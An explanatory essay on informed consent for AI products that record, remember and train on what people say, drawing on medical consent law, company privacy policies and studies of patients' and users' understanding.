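# Informed consent when AI systems record, remember and learn from people

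## What consent does, and what AI systems do with what people say

A person gives informed consent when they freely agree to something another party wants to do to them and understand what it involves. Surgeons ask for it before an operation, and researchers before a drug trial. According to the historical entry *Informed Consent*, the term first appeared in 1957, and serious discussion began only around 1972.

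Companies that make AI products now rely on something similar. Ambient scribes, AI tools that listen to a medical visit and draft the clinical note, need the patient's agreement to listen. Meeting recorders transcribe calls, chatbots carry details from one conversation into the next, and developers train new models on what users have typed or spoken. When someone objects, the usual answer is that the person agreed, or could have declined. The strength of that answer depends on what an agreement can do and what happens to the person's words.

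### A permission with conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* treats consent as a transaction in which person A consents to B's doing some act to A, under a certain description of that act. For example, a man who lets a physician touch his testicles to check for cancer has permitted a cancer exam, but not the same touch for some other purpose or by someone else. Millum and Bromwich, in *Informed Consent*, say that valid consent waives a right, and so permits an act that would otherwise violate it. If the physician lied about the purpose, the man's agreement waives nothing, and the touch is as wrong as it would have been without his agreement.

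Consent is needed only when an act would wrong someone without it. Nobody needs permission to remember what a friend said over dinner. If a company that stores a user's remark or learns from it does nothing more than someone remembering a conversation, it doesn't need consent either. Anyone who thinks the company does something more has to explain what that is.

The conditions for valid consent come from a murder trial at Nuremberg, where American judges heard the case against 23 defendants, 20 of them physicians, from December 1946 to July 1947 over experiments on concentration-camp inmates. The judges convicted 16 and, in August 1947, set out ten principles for research on human beings, the Nuremberg Code. The first principle makes the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". The subject must have legal capacity, be free of force, fraud, deceit and duress, and know and understand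 enough to reach an "enlightened decision", so the experimenter has to explain the purpose, duration, methods and foreseeable hazards beforehand. *Fifty Years Later* (Shuster, 1997) traces much of the wording to Leo Alexander and Andrew Ivy, two physicians who helped the prosecution. The judges made the demand for consent more emphatic, added the subject's right to end the experiment, and made whoever runs the experiment personally responsible for checking the quality of the consent. No country has adopted the whole Code as law, but its consent requirement went into a United Nations human rights covenant in 1966.

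Ethicists later sorted these demands into a standard list. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, found wide agreement on five elements. Capacity, which they call competence, is the ability to understand the matter and decide on it. Disclosure is what the party asking must tell the person asked, and understanding is what that person grasps, which may be much less. Voluntariness is freedom from coercion, manipulation and undue pressure. The fifth element is the consent itself, which Faden and Beauchamp say must be an authorisation, not just a yes. A child who submits to a spanking from the school principal goes along with it without giving permission, and in their view patients often do the same with doctors. Someone who authorises an act uses her own authority to give another person the right to do it, takes on some responsibility for the result,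 and knows that she is doing both.

Hospitals need something easier to check, so "informed consent" has gained a second meaning besides this one: consent that satisfies the institution's rules, whatever they are. Consent can meet one meaning without meeting the other. In Faden and Beauchamp's example, a 19-year-old thinks hard and gives a kidney to her twin, in a state where nobody under 21 can legally consent to surgery. She has authorised the operation as fully as anyone could, but her consent has no effect under the rules. The reverse case is more worrying for software, where a ticked box can satisfy every applicable rule even though the person who ticked it has authorised nothing. *Informed Consent* (Beauchamp and Faden, 1995) argues that autonomous choice should be the benchmark for judging the rules, though it allows institutions to weigh fairness and efficiency as well.

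### Why anyone should have to ask

Philosophers give several reasons for requiring consent. The simplest is that it protects patients, who care more about their own welfare than a careless or ambitious doctor does. Since the 1970s the dominant reason has been autonomy, a person's right to run her life by her own plans. Other philosophers argue that consent guards against abuses such as assault, deceit and exploitation, or that it maintains public trust in medicine. On the self-ownership view, a person's body is her property, so touching it without permission is trespass even if it does her good.

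People who value consent for different reasons will judge a company that quietly learns from a harmless remark differently. Someone who cares only about protection will find little wrong. Someone worried about abuse will want to know whether the company misled anybody, and someone worried about trust will ask what users would do if they found out. Someone who believes in self-ownership can object even without harm or deceit, but only if a person's words belong to her in roughly the way her body does, which needs a separate argument.

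Respect for autonomy is the most popular explanation of why consent is required, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case it has trouble with. A competent adult refuses a safe, urgent operation that would prevent a moderate disability. He has a medical fact wrong, and there is no time to correct him. Because he is misinformed, his refusal does not count as an autonomous decision. Yet current medical practice forbids a surgeon to operate on him by force, and most people would agree with it. Respect for autonomous decisions therefore cannot be the whole explanation. A refusal seems able to bind even when the same person, knowing just as little, could not have given valid consent. Defenders of autonomy can reply that the word here means a domain in which a person has the final say, informed or not. That accounts for the case, but the appeal to autonomy then no longer explains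 which things fall inside the domain. Hardly anyone disputes that surgery on a person's own body does, but most of the dispute about speaking to a machine is over whether the spoken words do.

### One sentence, three uses

Suppose Ana uses ChatGPT on her own laptop and paid account to record a call with her manager, and says during the call, "I have epilepsy, so I can't do night shifts."

Recording produces audio, a transcript and a summary. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Record*, the company uses the audio only for transcription, deletes it afterwards and does not train on it. The transcript and summary stay in Ana's chat history, on the systems of OpenAI and its service providers, for as long as she keeps the conversation. Once she deletes it, OpenAI removes them within 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. In the meantime, a limited number of staff and outside contractors may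 read user content for reasons OpenAI lists: investigating abuse or a security incident, giving support or fixing faults, handling legal matters, and improving its models if the user has not opted out. On a workplace account, the employer's administrator sets how long the text is kept, and on some plans a compliance interface captures it, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise compliance information for ChatGPT record mode*.

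This is the easiest of the three uses to undo, because the text is in a known place and Ana can delete it. But she cannot recall an email she has drafted from the notes and sent. Her manager's words are also in the transcript, but OpenAI leaves it to Ana to get his consent.

A memory feature stores information from past conversations and uses it in later ones, without changing the model itself. Software keeps a note, perhaps "has epilepsy, avoids night shifts", and when Ana asks for help with a holiday some months later, it gives the model the note along with her question. She gets an itinerary without an overnight flight. When OpenAI launched the feature in April 2024, ChatGPT relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember something. Since April 2025, a background process has also compiled notes from old conversations without any request. OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a stronger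 version in June 2026 that, in its example, rewrites a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore in the past tense once the trip is over. If the relevant setting is on, ChatGPT also draws on transcripts of old recordings in new conversations.

OpenAI holds the notes, and its rules on staff access cover user content in general, so they presumably cover the notes too. Ana can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary may leave details out. ChatGPT can also use remembered details to word a web search, and OpenAI says such searches go through outside search providers, so some of those details may reach other companies.

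A saved memory lasts until Ana deletes it, and it can survive even if she deletes the chat it came from. Deleting the memory also leaves the original sentence in the chat. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT bring the subject up less but does not erase the information from its source. To remove the fact, she has to delete it everywhere it is stored, including in files and connected apps. Even then, OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

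Training use means using people's data to change a model that will serve other people. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how probable the model makes each possible next word. In the basic form of training, software runs the model over a text, measures how poorly it predicted each word, and adjusts the weights slightly to make those words more probable. Each step replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the prediction error, the sum over the text of −log p(word | preceding words); ∇L points in the direction that increases L fastest; and η is a small step size. Developers also train on judgements about answers. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) describes human reviewers who assess the chatbot's responses and suggest better ones. In both kinds of training, Ana's sentence slightly changes weights that millions of other sentences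 also change.

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, compared the policies of six American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and concluded that all six appear to train on users' chats by default and that some offer no clear way to opt out. OpenAI exempts Ana's audio from this default, but it can train on her transcript unless she has switched off the training setting. Switching it off protects only new conversations, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026).

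Training also creates more copies of a chat and lets more people read it. If the user allows training, Anthropic may keep de-identified chats in its training pipelines for up to five years. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. It disconnects them from the user's account before contractors see them, but a conversation can identify a person without an account name. King and colleagues write that reporters who saw chats from Meta's contract reviewers identified at least one of the people in them.

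Deleting data removes the stored copies but doesn't change the weights of a model already trained on them. Anthropic explains in *How long do you store my data?* that a deleted chat stays out of future training but remains in training runs already under way and in models already trained. Similarly, Ivy admitted at Nuremberg that a volunteer whom researchers had already infected with malaria might have no real way to withdraw. Researchers are working on machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model, but users can't do this from a settings page.

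A stranger probably couldn't extract Ana's sentence from a model trained on it, because she said it only once, with no name attached. Controlled studies cited in *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) found that memorisation depends on how often an example appears relative to the size of the training data, and on when it appears. The risk is still real for some text. *TRAP* (2026) recounts how researchers, using only prompts, extracted word-for-word training data, including contact details, from an early OpenAI model and a commercial chatbot.

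### How far medicine is a guide

Ana resembles a patient in several ways. She knows far less than the party asking for her agreement. King and colleagues had to read 28 documents, including six for OpenAI alone, to establish what six companies do with chats. A user is unlikely to do that before asking about her seizures. She may also depend on the product, especially if her employer has chosen it or she has nobody else to ask. And as in a drug trial, neither side can be certain of the risk, because no one knows which extraction methods people will invent in the next five years.

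Medicine also distinguishes treatment from research. A doctor treating a patient is supposed to act for that patient. In research, as Shuster points out, the aim is to test a hypothesis whether or not this suits the subject, so patients' trust may be misplaced. Memory is more like treatment because Ana gets the better itinerary, while training is more like research because most of the gain goes to other people and the company. Medical rules tend to set stricter consent requirements for research than for equally intrusive care, although philosophers disagree about whether they should. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, Google does the opposite. It relies on the user's consent for Memory, but to improve its models with chats, it relies on its own and its users' "legitimate interests", a ground in data protection law that requires no consent. It does, however, ask for consent to use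 audio and live recordings to improve its services.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Medical consent matters in good part because it concerns the patient's body, and no one touches Ana's body. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin observed that he could move out of a house he disliked but not out of his body, and a chat log is more like the house. Something is still at stake for Ana, though, because the consent requirement in medical ethics also covers a person's private sphere, and a diagnosis is among the most private kinds of information.

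The harm to any one person is also usually small, and even medicine has lighter consent requirements when little is at stake. A nurse with many patients waiting does not have to explain the remote risks of a clean needle. American regulations let review boards drop the consent requirement for some research that carries minimal risk. Studies of anonymised health records are the closest match to training on chats. Their main danger is a data breach, a risk few patients could assess, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that consent might protect patients poorly and that law, technical safeguards and democratic decisions would do better. The requirements in ordinary commerce are lighter still. In most sales the seller has no legal duty to disclose everything relevant and check that the buyer has understood it, and a person who has sold a car cannot withdraw consent a week later.

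ChatGPT had 700 million users by August 2025, and a practice on that scale starts to resemble public health policy, such as traffic rules, which change without each driver's consent. But a traffic authority answers to a government that voters can remove, while a company that trains on chats profits from the data it asks for. Robust consent tends to matter more when the person asking has a greater conflict of interest and less oversight.

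A small average harm can also hide much larger harms to some people. *TRAP* cites a patient-level audit of medical imaging models that tested an attack for identifying whose scans had been in the training data. The attack barely beat chance overall but worked almost perfectly on some patients, who came disproportionately from under-represented groups. The size of the effect may well differ for chatbots. But if the pattern carries over, an estimate of the typical user's risk will be of little use to people whose data is unusual.

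## What people must be told

Doctors cannot tell patients everything about an operation, and companies cannot explain everything they do with a conversation, so a duty to disclose needs a rule about what they may leave out. Courts have judged doctors' disclosures by what other doctors tell their patients, by what a reasonable patient would want to know and, more recently, by what the particular patient would want to know.

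Suppose a doctor uses an ambient scribe whose vendor keeps the audio of each visit for up to a year and studies it to improve the product. She tells a patient, "I use an AI tool that listens and drafts my notes. Is that all right?" The patient says yes. Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues' *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which a New York internist recalls a product team saying that it would store visit data for up to a year and study the transcripts. Whether the doctor has told her patient enough depends on which rule applies.

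### What other doctors say

The traditional rule, called the professional standard, requires a doctor to disclose what a reasonable doctor would disclose in the same circumstances. American states have split roughly evenly between this rule and one based on the patient's needs. New York follows the professional standard in its statute, the New York State Senate's *Limitation of medical, dental or podiatric malpractice action* (2014), which judges disclosure of risks, benefits and alternatives by what a reasonable practitioner would have said.

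Disclosures about AI scribes are usually short. CTRC's *Ambient Listening AI Scribe Consent Guide* (2026) advises Californian physicians to explain the tool in plain language, allow an easy opt-out and write in the chart "AI scribe explained; patient verbally consented/declined". The approved chart entry in Northern Light Health's *Artificial Intelligence Consent Documentation* (2025) records that the patient heard about the AI, had a chance to decline and did not object. The doctor in the example could truthfully make either entry, but neither would show whether she had mentioned the audio.

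The *Suggested Patient Consent Script and Documentation Statement*, from the University of Calgary's Cumming School of Medicine, tells users to adapt the script to whether the tool stores or deletes audio. CHCANYS's *Patient Informed Consent to the Use of Ambient Intelligence Tools*, a draft for health centres in New York, compares the tool to another person in the room taking notes. The comparison fairly describes how the tool drafts notes, but it could mislead patients because a human note-taker does not normally leave with a recording of their voice.

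Practice can also fall short of the guidance. The review *For the record* cites a survey of general practitioners in which only 66% had read the terms and conditions of their voice tool and only 59% routinely asked for consent. The doctor in the example did ask, so by the standard of these colleagues she has probably said enough.

### What a reasonable patient would want to know

In December 1958 Jerry Canterbury, who was 19, developed severe pain between his shoulder blades. The neurosurgeon William Spence operated on his spine two months later without mentioning that roughly 1% of such operations lead to paralysis. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence told her it was no more serious than any other. A day after surgery Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. He still needed crutches at the trial in 1968. Spence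 testified that he considered it bad practice to tell patients about the risk, partly because it might deter them from surgery they needed.

In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the federal appeals court in Washington refused to let medical custom set the limits of disclosure and sent the case back for a jury to decide. The judges doubted that a real custom existed, and they worried that courts would mistake a habit of silence for a considered professional view. Following even a real custom would let doctors control a decision that belonged to the patient. A doctor's training helps her estimate a risk such as paralysis, but it gives her no special authority over whether the patient should hear about it.

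Their doubt about custom applies well to AI scribes, because a profession can hardly have a settled view on disclosing facts that many of its members don't know. Many of the physicians in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* struggled to answer questions about data storage, access and breaches.

The court's own test was that doctors must disclose material risks. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position, as the doctor knows or should know it, would probably give it weight when deciding on the treatment. Both likelihood and severity count, so even a very small chance of death may be material. The judges rejected "full" disclosure as unrealistic. A doctor need not mention dangers that ordinary people know about, such as infection after surgery, or dangers the patient has already discovered.

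The choice of rule seems to affect who wins in court. *Geographic Variation in Informed Consent Law* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2007) analysed 714 jury verdicts in consent cases from 25 states between 1985 and 2002. Patients won 27% of cases in states with a patient-based standard and 17% in states with a professional one. In other malpractice cases, patients won at almost the same rate in the two groups of states (36% and 37%), so the gap probably doesn't come from some states' juries favouring patients in general. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of a patient winning a consent case were about twice as high under the patient-based standard.

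The doctor in the example has said too little by this test. Few patients would guess from "drafts my notes" that a company will keep recordings of their voices for a year and use them for its own purposes, and a reasonable patient would almost certainly give that some weight. The doctor can leave out the risk of hacking, because most patients know that hackers sometimes steal computer records.

### What this patient would want to know

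The judges in *Canterbury* decided against requiring doctors to disclose whatever the individual patient would find significant, because a doctor would have to guess at views she had no way of knowing. Twenty years later, the High Court of Australia avoided this problem in *Rogers v Whitaker*. It kept the reasonable-person test but held that a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that the particular patient would give it weight. The patient in that case was already blind in one eye, faced a risk of blindness in the other and had asked anxiously about risks.

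The UK Supreme Court adopted the addition in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Mrs Montgomery, who had diabetes, had told her obstetrician, Dr McLellan, more than once that she was worried about giving birth vaginally. She faced a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which the baby's shoulders get stuck. Dr McLellan did not tell her about this risk. The doctor's policy was not to mention it, because she believed that most women who heard of it would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was against their interests. The baby suffered an injury that a caesarean would have prevented.

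Mrs Montgomery won in the Supreme Court. The lower courts had concentrated on the small risk of grave injury to the baby, but the Supreme Court said that a risk's materiality can't be reduced to a percentage. It also depends on what the harm would mean in the patient's life, what she hopes to gain from the treatment and what alternatives she has. The justices rejected the idea that a doctor could wait for the patient to ask about a risk before disclosing it, since the patients who know least are the least able to ask. They also said that a doctor doesn't fulfil her duty by "bombarding" a patient with technical detail or routinely collecting a signature. A patient may, however, make clear that she doesn't want to be told about the risks.

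The second route matters most for patients with unusual concerns. *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences* (Gerke and Simon, 2025) discusses a hypothetical patient, XY, who wants to ask a doctor about cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms. XY has refused the scribe on a written form, for fear of leaving audio evidence of drug use. Another patient might not care how long the vendor keeps the audio, but the signed refusal gives XY's doctor good reason to think that XY will. If XY had kept the worry private, the doctor would have to tell XY only what a reasonable patient in XY's position would want to know. The particular-patient test therefore helps people who have shown some sign of concern, but does little for those who don't know there is anything to be concerned about.

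In Britain, doctors must also tell patients about reasonable alternatives, and the Supreme Court held in 2023 that professional practice still determines which alternatives are reasonable, according to Crown Office Chambers' *McCulloch* (2023), a summary by London barristers. The ruling concerns treatments, but a similar rule could be applied to AI scribes, where the obvious alternative is for the doctor to write the note herself. If enough doctors stopped doing that, the profession could come to regard it as unreasonable, and doctors might no longer tell patients that they could ask for it.

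### When patients heard more

Spence and McLellan both kept quiet about a risk partly because they expected patients who knew about it to refuse. The Supreme Court treated McLellan's expectation as evidence that the risk mattered to patients. For AI scribes, there is a rough measure of how many patients would change their answer.

Lawrence and colleagues studied a trial of ambient scribes at NYU Langone Health, a large academic health system in New York City. They contacted 34 clinicians who had taken part in an early pilot, and 18 agreed to be observed introducing the tool to patients and to be interviewed afterwards. The researchers separately recruited 103 NYU Langone patients who reported having had a visit with a scribe, using Dscout, a commercial platform that runs surveys in an app. Each patient completed a 60-minute survey for $30.

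The researchers compared two consent scripts. The brief one gave basic information about the tool, and the expanded one added details about its AI features, data storage and corporate involvement. After the brief script, 84 patients (81.6%) agreed, compared with 57 (55.3%) after the expanded one.

Both percentages are out of 103, which suggests that the same people responded to both scripts. If they did, at least 27 of the 84 agreements to the brief script, or about a third, depended on what it left out. The number could be as high as 46, because some or all of the 19 people who did not agree to the brief script may have accepted the expanded one, and for each who did, one more person must have switched from yes to no.

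The expanded script added several details at once, so these figures can't show how many patients objected to storage itself. Other answers suggest that patients cared a good deal about how their data was handled. Sixty-one patients (59.2%) did not want the vendor to have their data. Nearly all patients said it was important or very important to their decision to know how the tool used the audio (99 patients), where the audio went (99) and who had access to it (101).

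These ratings are more direct evidence of materiality than the 27 changed answers. A fact can be material to someone who would have agreed anyway, because the test is whether she would give it weight. The D.C. Circuit treated whether she would have refused as a separate question, part of proving that silence caused the harm, and asked what a prudent person would have done. More than half of the NYU patients still said yes to the expanded script, so a jury could find that the doctor had withheld a material fact but that a prudent patient would have agreed.

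The answers to the scripts were almost certainly hypothetical, although Lawrence and colleagues write that patients "consented". The survey mixed accounts of real visits with imagined scenarios, and a patient couldn't have given two different answers at the start of one real visit. Saying no in an app is also easier than saying no to a doctor. The NYU researchers cite an evaluation of more than 2.5 million uses at the health system Kaiser Permanente. Fewer than 0.5% of patients there refused when clinics used standard signs or spoken explanations.

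A low refusal rate doesn't prove that patients are content, however. *Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes*, a Stanford study, surveyed 2,202 patients after real visits with a scribe. Most (73.6%) wanted their clinician to use it again, but 18.9% did not. The two health systems may differ, but the gap between the 0.5% refusal rate and this 18.9% suggests that some patients accept a tool they would rather do without. If so, a real clinic that read out the expanded script would probably see far fewer refusals than the NYU survey, even if its patients disliked the arrangement just as much.

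The NYU sample is also narrow. The participants came from one health system, all spoke English, and about four in five had a college degree or postgraduate education. Their average age was 37, while most of the Stanford patients were at least 70. People who answer paid surveys in an app may worry less than others about sharing data. If so, the study would understate the effect of the longer script, but nobody has tested this. *For the record* repeats the same two percentages, so it is not a second measurement. The exact size of the drop is therefore uncertain, but several answers besides those to the two scripts also support the finding that patients care where their audio goes.

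Many patients in the survey also expected to change what they say when a visit is recorded. For a routine physical examination, 65 of the 103 patients expected to behave as usual. But 36 (35.0%) said they would probably censor themselves when discussing mental health, 42 (40.8%) when discussing sexual health and 53 (51.5%) when discussing illicit activity. Eighty wanted to know whether talking about something illegal in a recorded visit carried legal risks.

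A long explanation of vendors and servers could frighten a patient into hiding drug use from her doctor, and she may get worse care as a result. This is a serious argument against saying too much. But if she speaks freely only because nobody has told her who keeps the audio, the doctor is getting her candour by withholding something she would have wanted to know. It is better to tell her early and offer to switch off the recording tool before the sensitive part of the visit.

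### Whether the law requires it

American doctors probably have no general legal duty to tell patients about AI scribes. Gerke and Simon reason that the duty to obtain informed consent covers risks that would matter when a patient decides whether to accept a proposed therapy. With a few exceptions, doctors don't have to disclose even AI that helps them decide which treatment to recommend, and current scribes have no part in that decision. The doctrine also usually applies to a treatment or a medical or surgical procedure. A tool that only transcribes is probably neither, and federal law probably doesn't class it as a medical device.

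They think newer rules do not fill the gap. A federal transparency rule for certain health algorithms applies to software developers but typically not to physicians. California requires providers to tell patients when AI wrote a message about clinical matters, unless a physician has read and reviewed it.

New York's statute supports their conclusion. It limits these claims to non-emergency treatment, procedures or surgery, and to diagnostic procedures that invade the body, according to PocketLaw's *Limitation of medical, dental or podiatric malpractice action*. A patient in the NYU study would therefore have had little chance of suing on this ground over audio storage that nobody had mentioned. The conclusion is still only probable, because there is little case law on AI disclosure, as Gerke points out in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025). It also assumes that scribes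 only do documentation, but one NYU physician complained that the tool had given a patient a diagnosis the physician didn't think he had.

Other laws partly protect the patient. Recording laws may require separate consent, and HIPAA, the main American health privacy law, covers the clinic and probably the vendor. But HIPAA stops applying to data once the clinic has properly removed identifying details such as names and addresses. Gerke and Simon warn that others can often still work out whom such data describes, and that a clinic may need special technology to disguise a voice. A patient who hears only that privacy law protects her data may not realise that the clinic can share a de-identified version.

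The law does not settle what a doctor ought to tell patients. A patient can recover damages for negligence only if the undisclosed risk came about and harmed her, and if she would have refused after a proper warning. Someone whose voice recording is stored unnoticed on a vendor's server has no such injury. But consent can be invalid without injury. A physician who lies to get a patient's agreement to an examination wrongs her even if the examination does no harm. Gerke and Simon likewise think the ethical duty to disclose is probably broader than the legal one, because patients are entitled to make decisions with the relevant information.

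The lack of a legal duty to explain the tool's risks can also make honest disclosure harder, because doctors have less reason to learn about those risks. A doctor who hasn't learned about them can't answer a patient's questions, and the patient may trust her less and tell her less.

There is a good case against telling patients about every AI tool. Mello, Char and Xu (2025) observe in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* that doctors don't usually discuss automatic electrocardiogram readers or reference software with patients, though both affect treatment. According to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, Mello and colleagues caution that disclosing every tool would be impractical and could overwhelm patients and erode their trust. One NYU clinician called a consent conversation with an explanation "a waste of time" when every second of the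 visit counts, and another had found that merely asking made patients suspicious.

Doctors' limited time is a good reason not to list every algorithm in use, but a much weaker reason to leave out that the vendor keeps the audio for up to a year. Software that reads a heart trace helps the doctor treat the patient, while the stored audio helps the vendor improve its product. The doctor needs to add only one sentence: "The company that makes it keeps the recording for up to a year to improve its software." In *Montgomery*, the UK Supreme Court considered the objection about time and answered that a legal duty is useful because it makes hurried doctors stop and talk.

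### What chatbot companies put in writing

A chatbot user has no doctor to question and must rely on the written policies. To test these policies, King and colleagues collected what a diligent user could find. They studied the six American developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. By some estimates, these developers account for nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. The researchers started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed the links that concerned its chatbot. They also opened new accounts and gathered the documents linked from the sign-up process, the chat window and the settings.

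The team coded the 28 documents by hand, and a second member checked each coder's work. Most of the categories came from California's consumer privacy law, with some from European law and some the team created for AI training. The team did not use language models for the coding because it didn't trust the results.

King and colleagues found that nearly every company disclosed practices in secondary documents that its main policy left out. OpenAI's terms were spread over the main policy, a data processing addendum and four help pages. Amazon's main policy did not mention AI training; the notice that Amazon might use chats to improve its models appeared in the chat window. Most companies email users about substantial changes to the main policy, but not when they change or add a secondary one, the researchers note. A user could therefore read the main policy carefully, watch for updates and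 still miss practices disclosed elsewhere.

The researchers could not tell from the documents how any of the six companies stored and processed chats and memories before training, or when, if ever, the companies separated them from the user's identity. They also could not tell whether every kind of stored data, including memories, was used for training unless the user opted out. Only Microsoft described removing particular personal details, such as names and phone numbers, from chats before training. Amazon, Google and Meta did not say whether they de-identified personal data for training.

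The study relies on what companies are willing to state in their policies, and their practices could be better or worse. King and colleagues generally assume that phrases such as "may use" mean a company does train on the data, which is reasonable but unconfirmed. Their conclusion that all six companies train by default is also less certain for Amazon, which their summary table marks as "not specified". They write that OpenAI trains on uploaded files and images, but another of their tables lists both as "not specified".

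Anthropic has made the clearest change since May 2025. It used to train on ordinary chats only if users opted in, but in August 2025 it announced an opt-out system, which took effect that September. OpenAI has since published more about memory, but the material remains scattered and the important facts are no easier to find. To trace what happens to Ana's sentence about epilepsy, a reader has to consult separate OpenAI pages on recording, workplace compliance, memory and training.

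A professional standard would do little to change this, because if most companies put important terms in secondary documents, each can point to the others and call the practice normal. The judges in *Canterbury* feared something similar. A reasonable-person standard would require each company to put the few facts most likely to matter where users will see them before they start typing. By that standard, 28 documents can be poor disclosure even if every sentence in them is true, just as a doctor can't satisfy *Montgomery* by overwhelming a patient with detail.

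The particular-person test is awkward to apply to AI companies. A doctor knows some patients well, while a company with hundreds of millions of users might say that it knows none of them. A memory feature weakens that excuse. If ChatGPT has stored a note that Ana has epilepsy, OpenAI holds information suggesting that she would care how it handles health data. It could use the note to give her a more relevant warning, but she might object to that use too. A sensible compromise is to tell all users, when they switch the feature on, the facts that would matter to someone with something sensitive to hide.

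### The facts that matter

The lists below leave out risks that nobody can yet describe and things most people already know, such as the general possibility of a data breach. Everything else in the policies can be provided through a link.

Before a recording starts, people need to know:

- which company receives the audio, who can hear it or read the transcript, and how long each lasts
- whether the company will use either one for its own purposes, such as improving its product
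- whether anyone could use the recording against them in a legal case
- how to refuse or stop the recording, and what will happen instead.

Before a memory feature starts, they need to know:

- that it may store details they never asked it to remember
- where those details may turn up again, including web searches that reach other companies
- whether the company also trains models on them
- that the list of memories on the screen may be incomplete, and what they must delete to remove a fact completely.

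Before a company trains on their conversations, they need to know:

- that it will use their words to change a model that serves other people, and whether this happens unless they object
- whether staff or contractors may read the conversations, and how long the company keeps those copies
- that deleting a chat does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it
- that there is a small chance of a model reproducing some of its training text word for word.

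## How much people understand of what they agree to

A company could tell its users every fact on these lists and many of them could still misunderstand, because people skim, misread and forget. Medical researchers have measured this problem for decades by questioning people about the trials they had joined. Such tests are scarce for AI products. A few researchers have checked what chatbot users know, while surveys about AI scribes have mostly asked patients how they feel about the tools.

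### What trial participants grasp

*Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies covering 135 groups of 8 to 1,789 people. Most of the groups were adult patients, and about a quarter were parents or guardians deciding for a child. The researchers pooled the results to estimate how many people had understood each part of the consent information.

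| What participants needed to understand | Share who did |
|---|---|
| They could leave the trial at any time | 75.8% |
| They were taking part in research | 74.7% |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% |
| The potential benefits | 74.0% |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% |
| The risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| The confidentiality of their information | 66.2% |
| Other treatment was available if they left | 64.1% |
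| The trial was comparing treatments | 62.9% |
| Success was uncertain | 62.4% |
| At least one risk, by name | 54.9% |
| Placebo (a dummy treatment) | 53.3% |
| Randomisation (chance decides who gets which treatment) | 52.1% |

Participants best understood their rights and least understood how the trial worked. But studies tested understanding in quite different ways. Joffe and colleagues (2001) mailed a questionnaire, which 207 American cancer patients answered 3 to 14 days after the consent process. Griffin and colleagues (2006) interviewed 1,789 people roughly five years after a cholesterol trial.

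Measured understanding depends on how and when people are tested. When researchers asked open questions, fewer people could explain the study's purpose, say that it was voluntary, say that they could leave, or name a risk. Multiple-choice questions reveal part of the answer, so Nguyen and colleagues think open questions may measure understanding better. A delay before testing also lowered scores on confidentiality and on naming a risk, though some of these people may have understood when they signed and forgotten later. Forgetting matters more for a chatbot setting that stays on for years than for an operation that is over in an hour.

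A valid decision usually requires several of these facts at once, and the share of people who know all of them can be much lower than any single figure. The pooled figures are 75.8% for the right to leave, 69.6% for the purpose, 67.0% for the risks and 66.2% for confidentiality. The share who know all four can't exceed the lowest of these, 66.2%. If knowing one fact had no bearing on knowing the others, the share would be 0.758 × 0.696 × 0.670 × 0.662, or about 23%. Well-educated or attentive people probably do better on several items, which would push the share above 23%. The calculation is only an illustration, since each percentage pools a different set of studies and no single group of patients produced all four.

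Understanding also varies widely around the averages. In *The reality of informed consent*, Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021) reviewed 14 studies that used questionnaires to test what participants knew. Correct answers about randomisation ranged from 10% among Argentine rheumatology patients to 96% in one group of Americans considering an HIV vaccine trial. In a malaria vaccine study in Mali, 85% of urban participants but only 21% of rural ones understood that taking part was voluntary. When Ponzio and colleagues (2018) let people look up the answers in the consent form, scores on confidentiality still ranged from 29% to 93.1%.

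Pietrzykowski and Smilowska conclude that only a small minority of participants understood placebos, randomisation and risks. But their own table shows that in most of the studies that tested randomisation, about half the participants or more understood it. Their discussion also reports that 69.6% understood the purpose of the study and 54.9% could name a risk, as if these were results of their review. Both figures come from the earlier meta-analysis, so they do not independently confirm it.

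In one of the 14 studies, Bertoli and colleagues (2007) asked 105 trial participants in Argentina to rate their own knowledge and then tested it. While 51.4% rated their knowledge as high, only 14.3% scored high on the test. People's own reports that they understand may therefore be poor evidence that they do, which is especially useful to know when judging research on AI.

Understanding does not seem to have improved with time. Nguyen and colleagues found no significant change over 30 years in trial participants' understanding of any item, despite new international guidelines and many attempts to improve consent. They suggest that understanding may have reached its ceiling, that trials may have become harder to explain, that investigators may have made too little effort, or that the analysis may have lacked the power to detect a modest gain. Whichever is right, companies have little reason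 to expect users to understand data policies better just because the policies have been around longer.

### What chatbot users believe

People who join a trial normally have someone explain it to them, whereas chatbot users have a settings page. The most direct test of whether users understand such pages is *Hoovered up as a data point*, a survey by Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025) of 211 British adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. The researchers designed an unbranded settings page for a fictional chatbot and asked participants what would happen if the user switched off training, deleted all chats or deleted the account.

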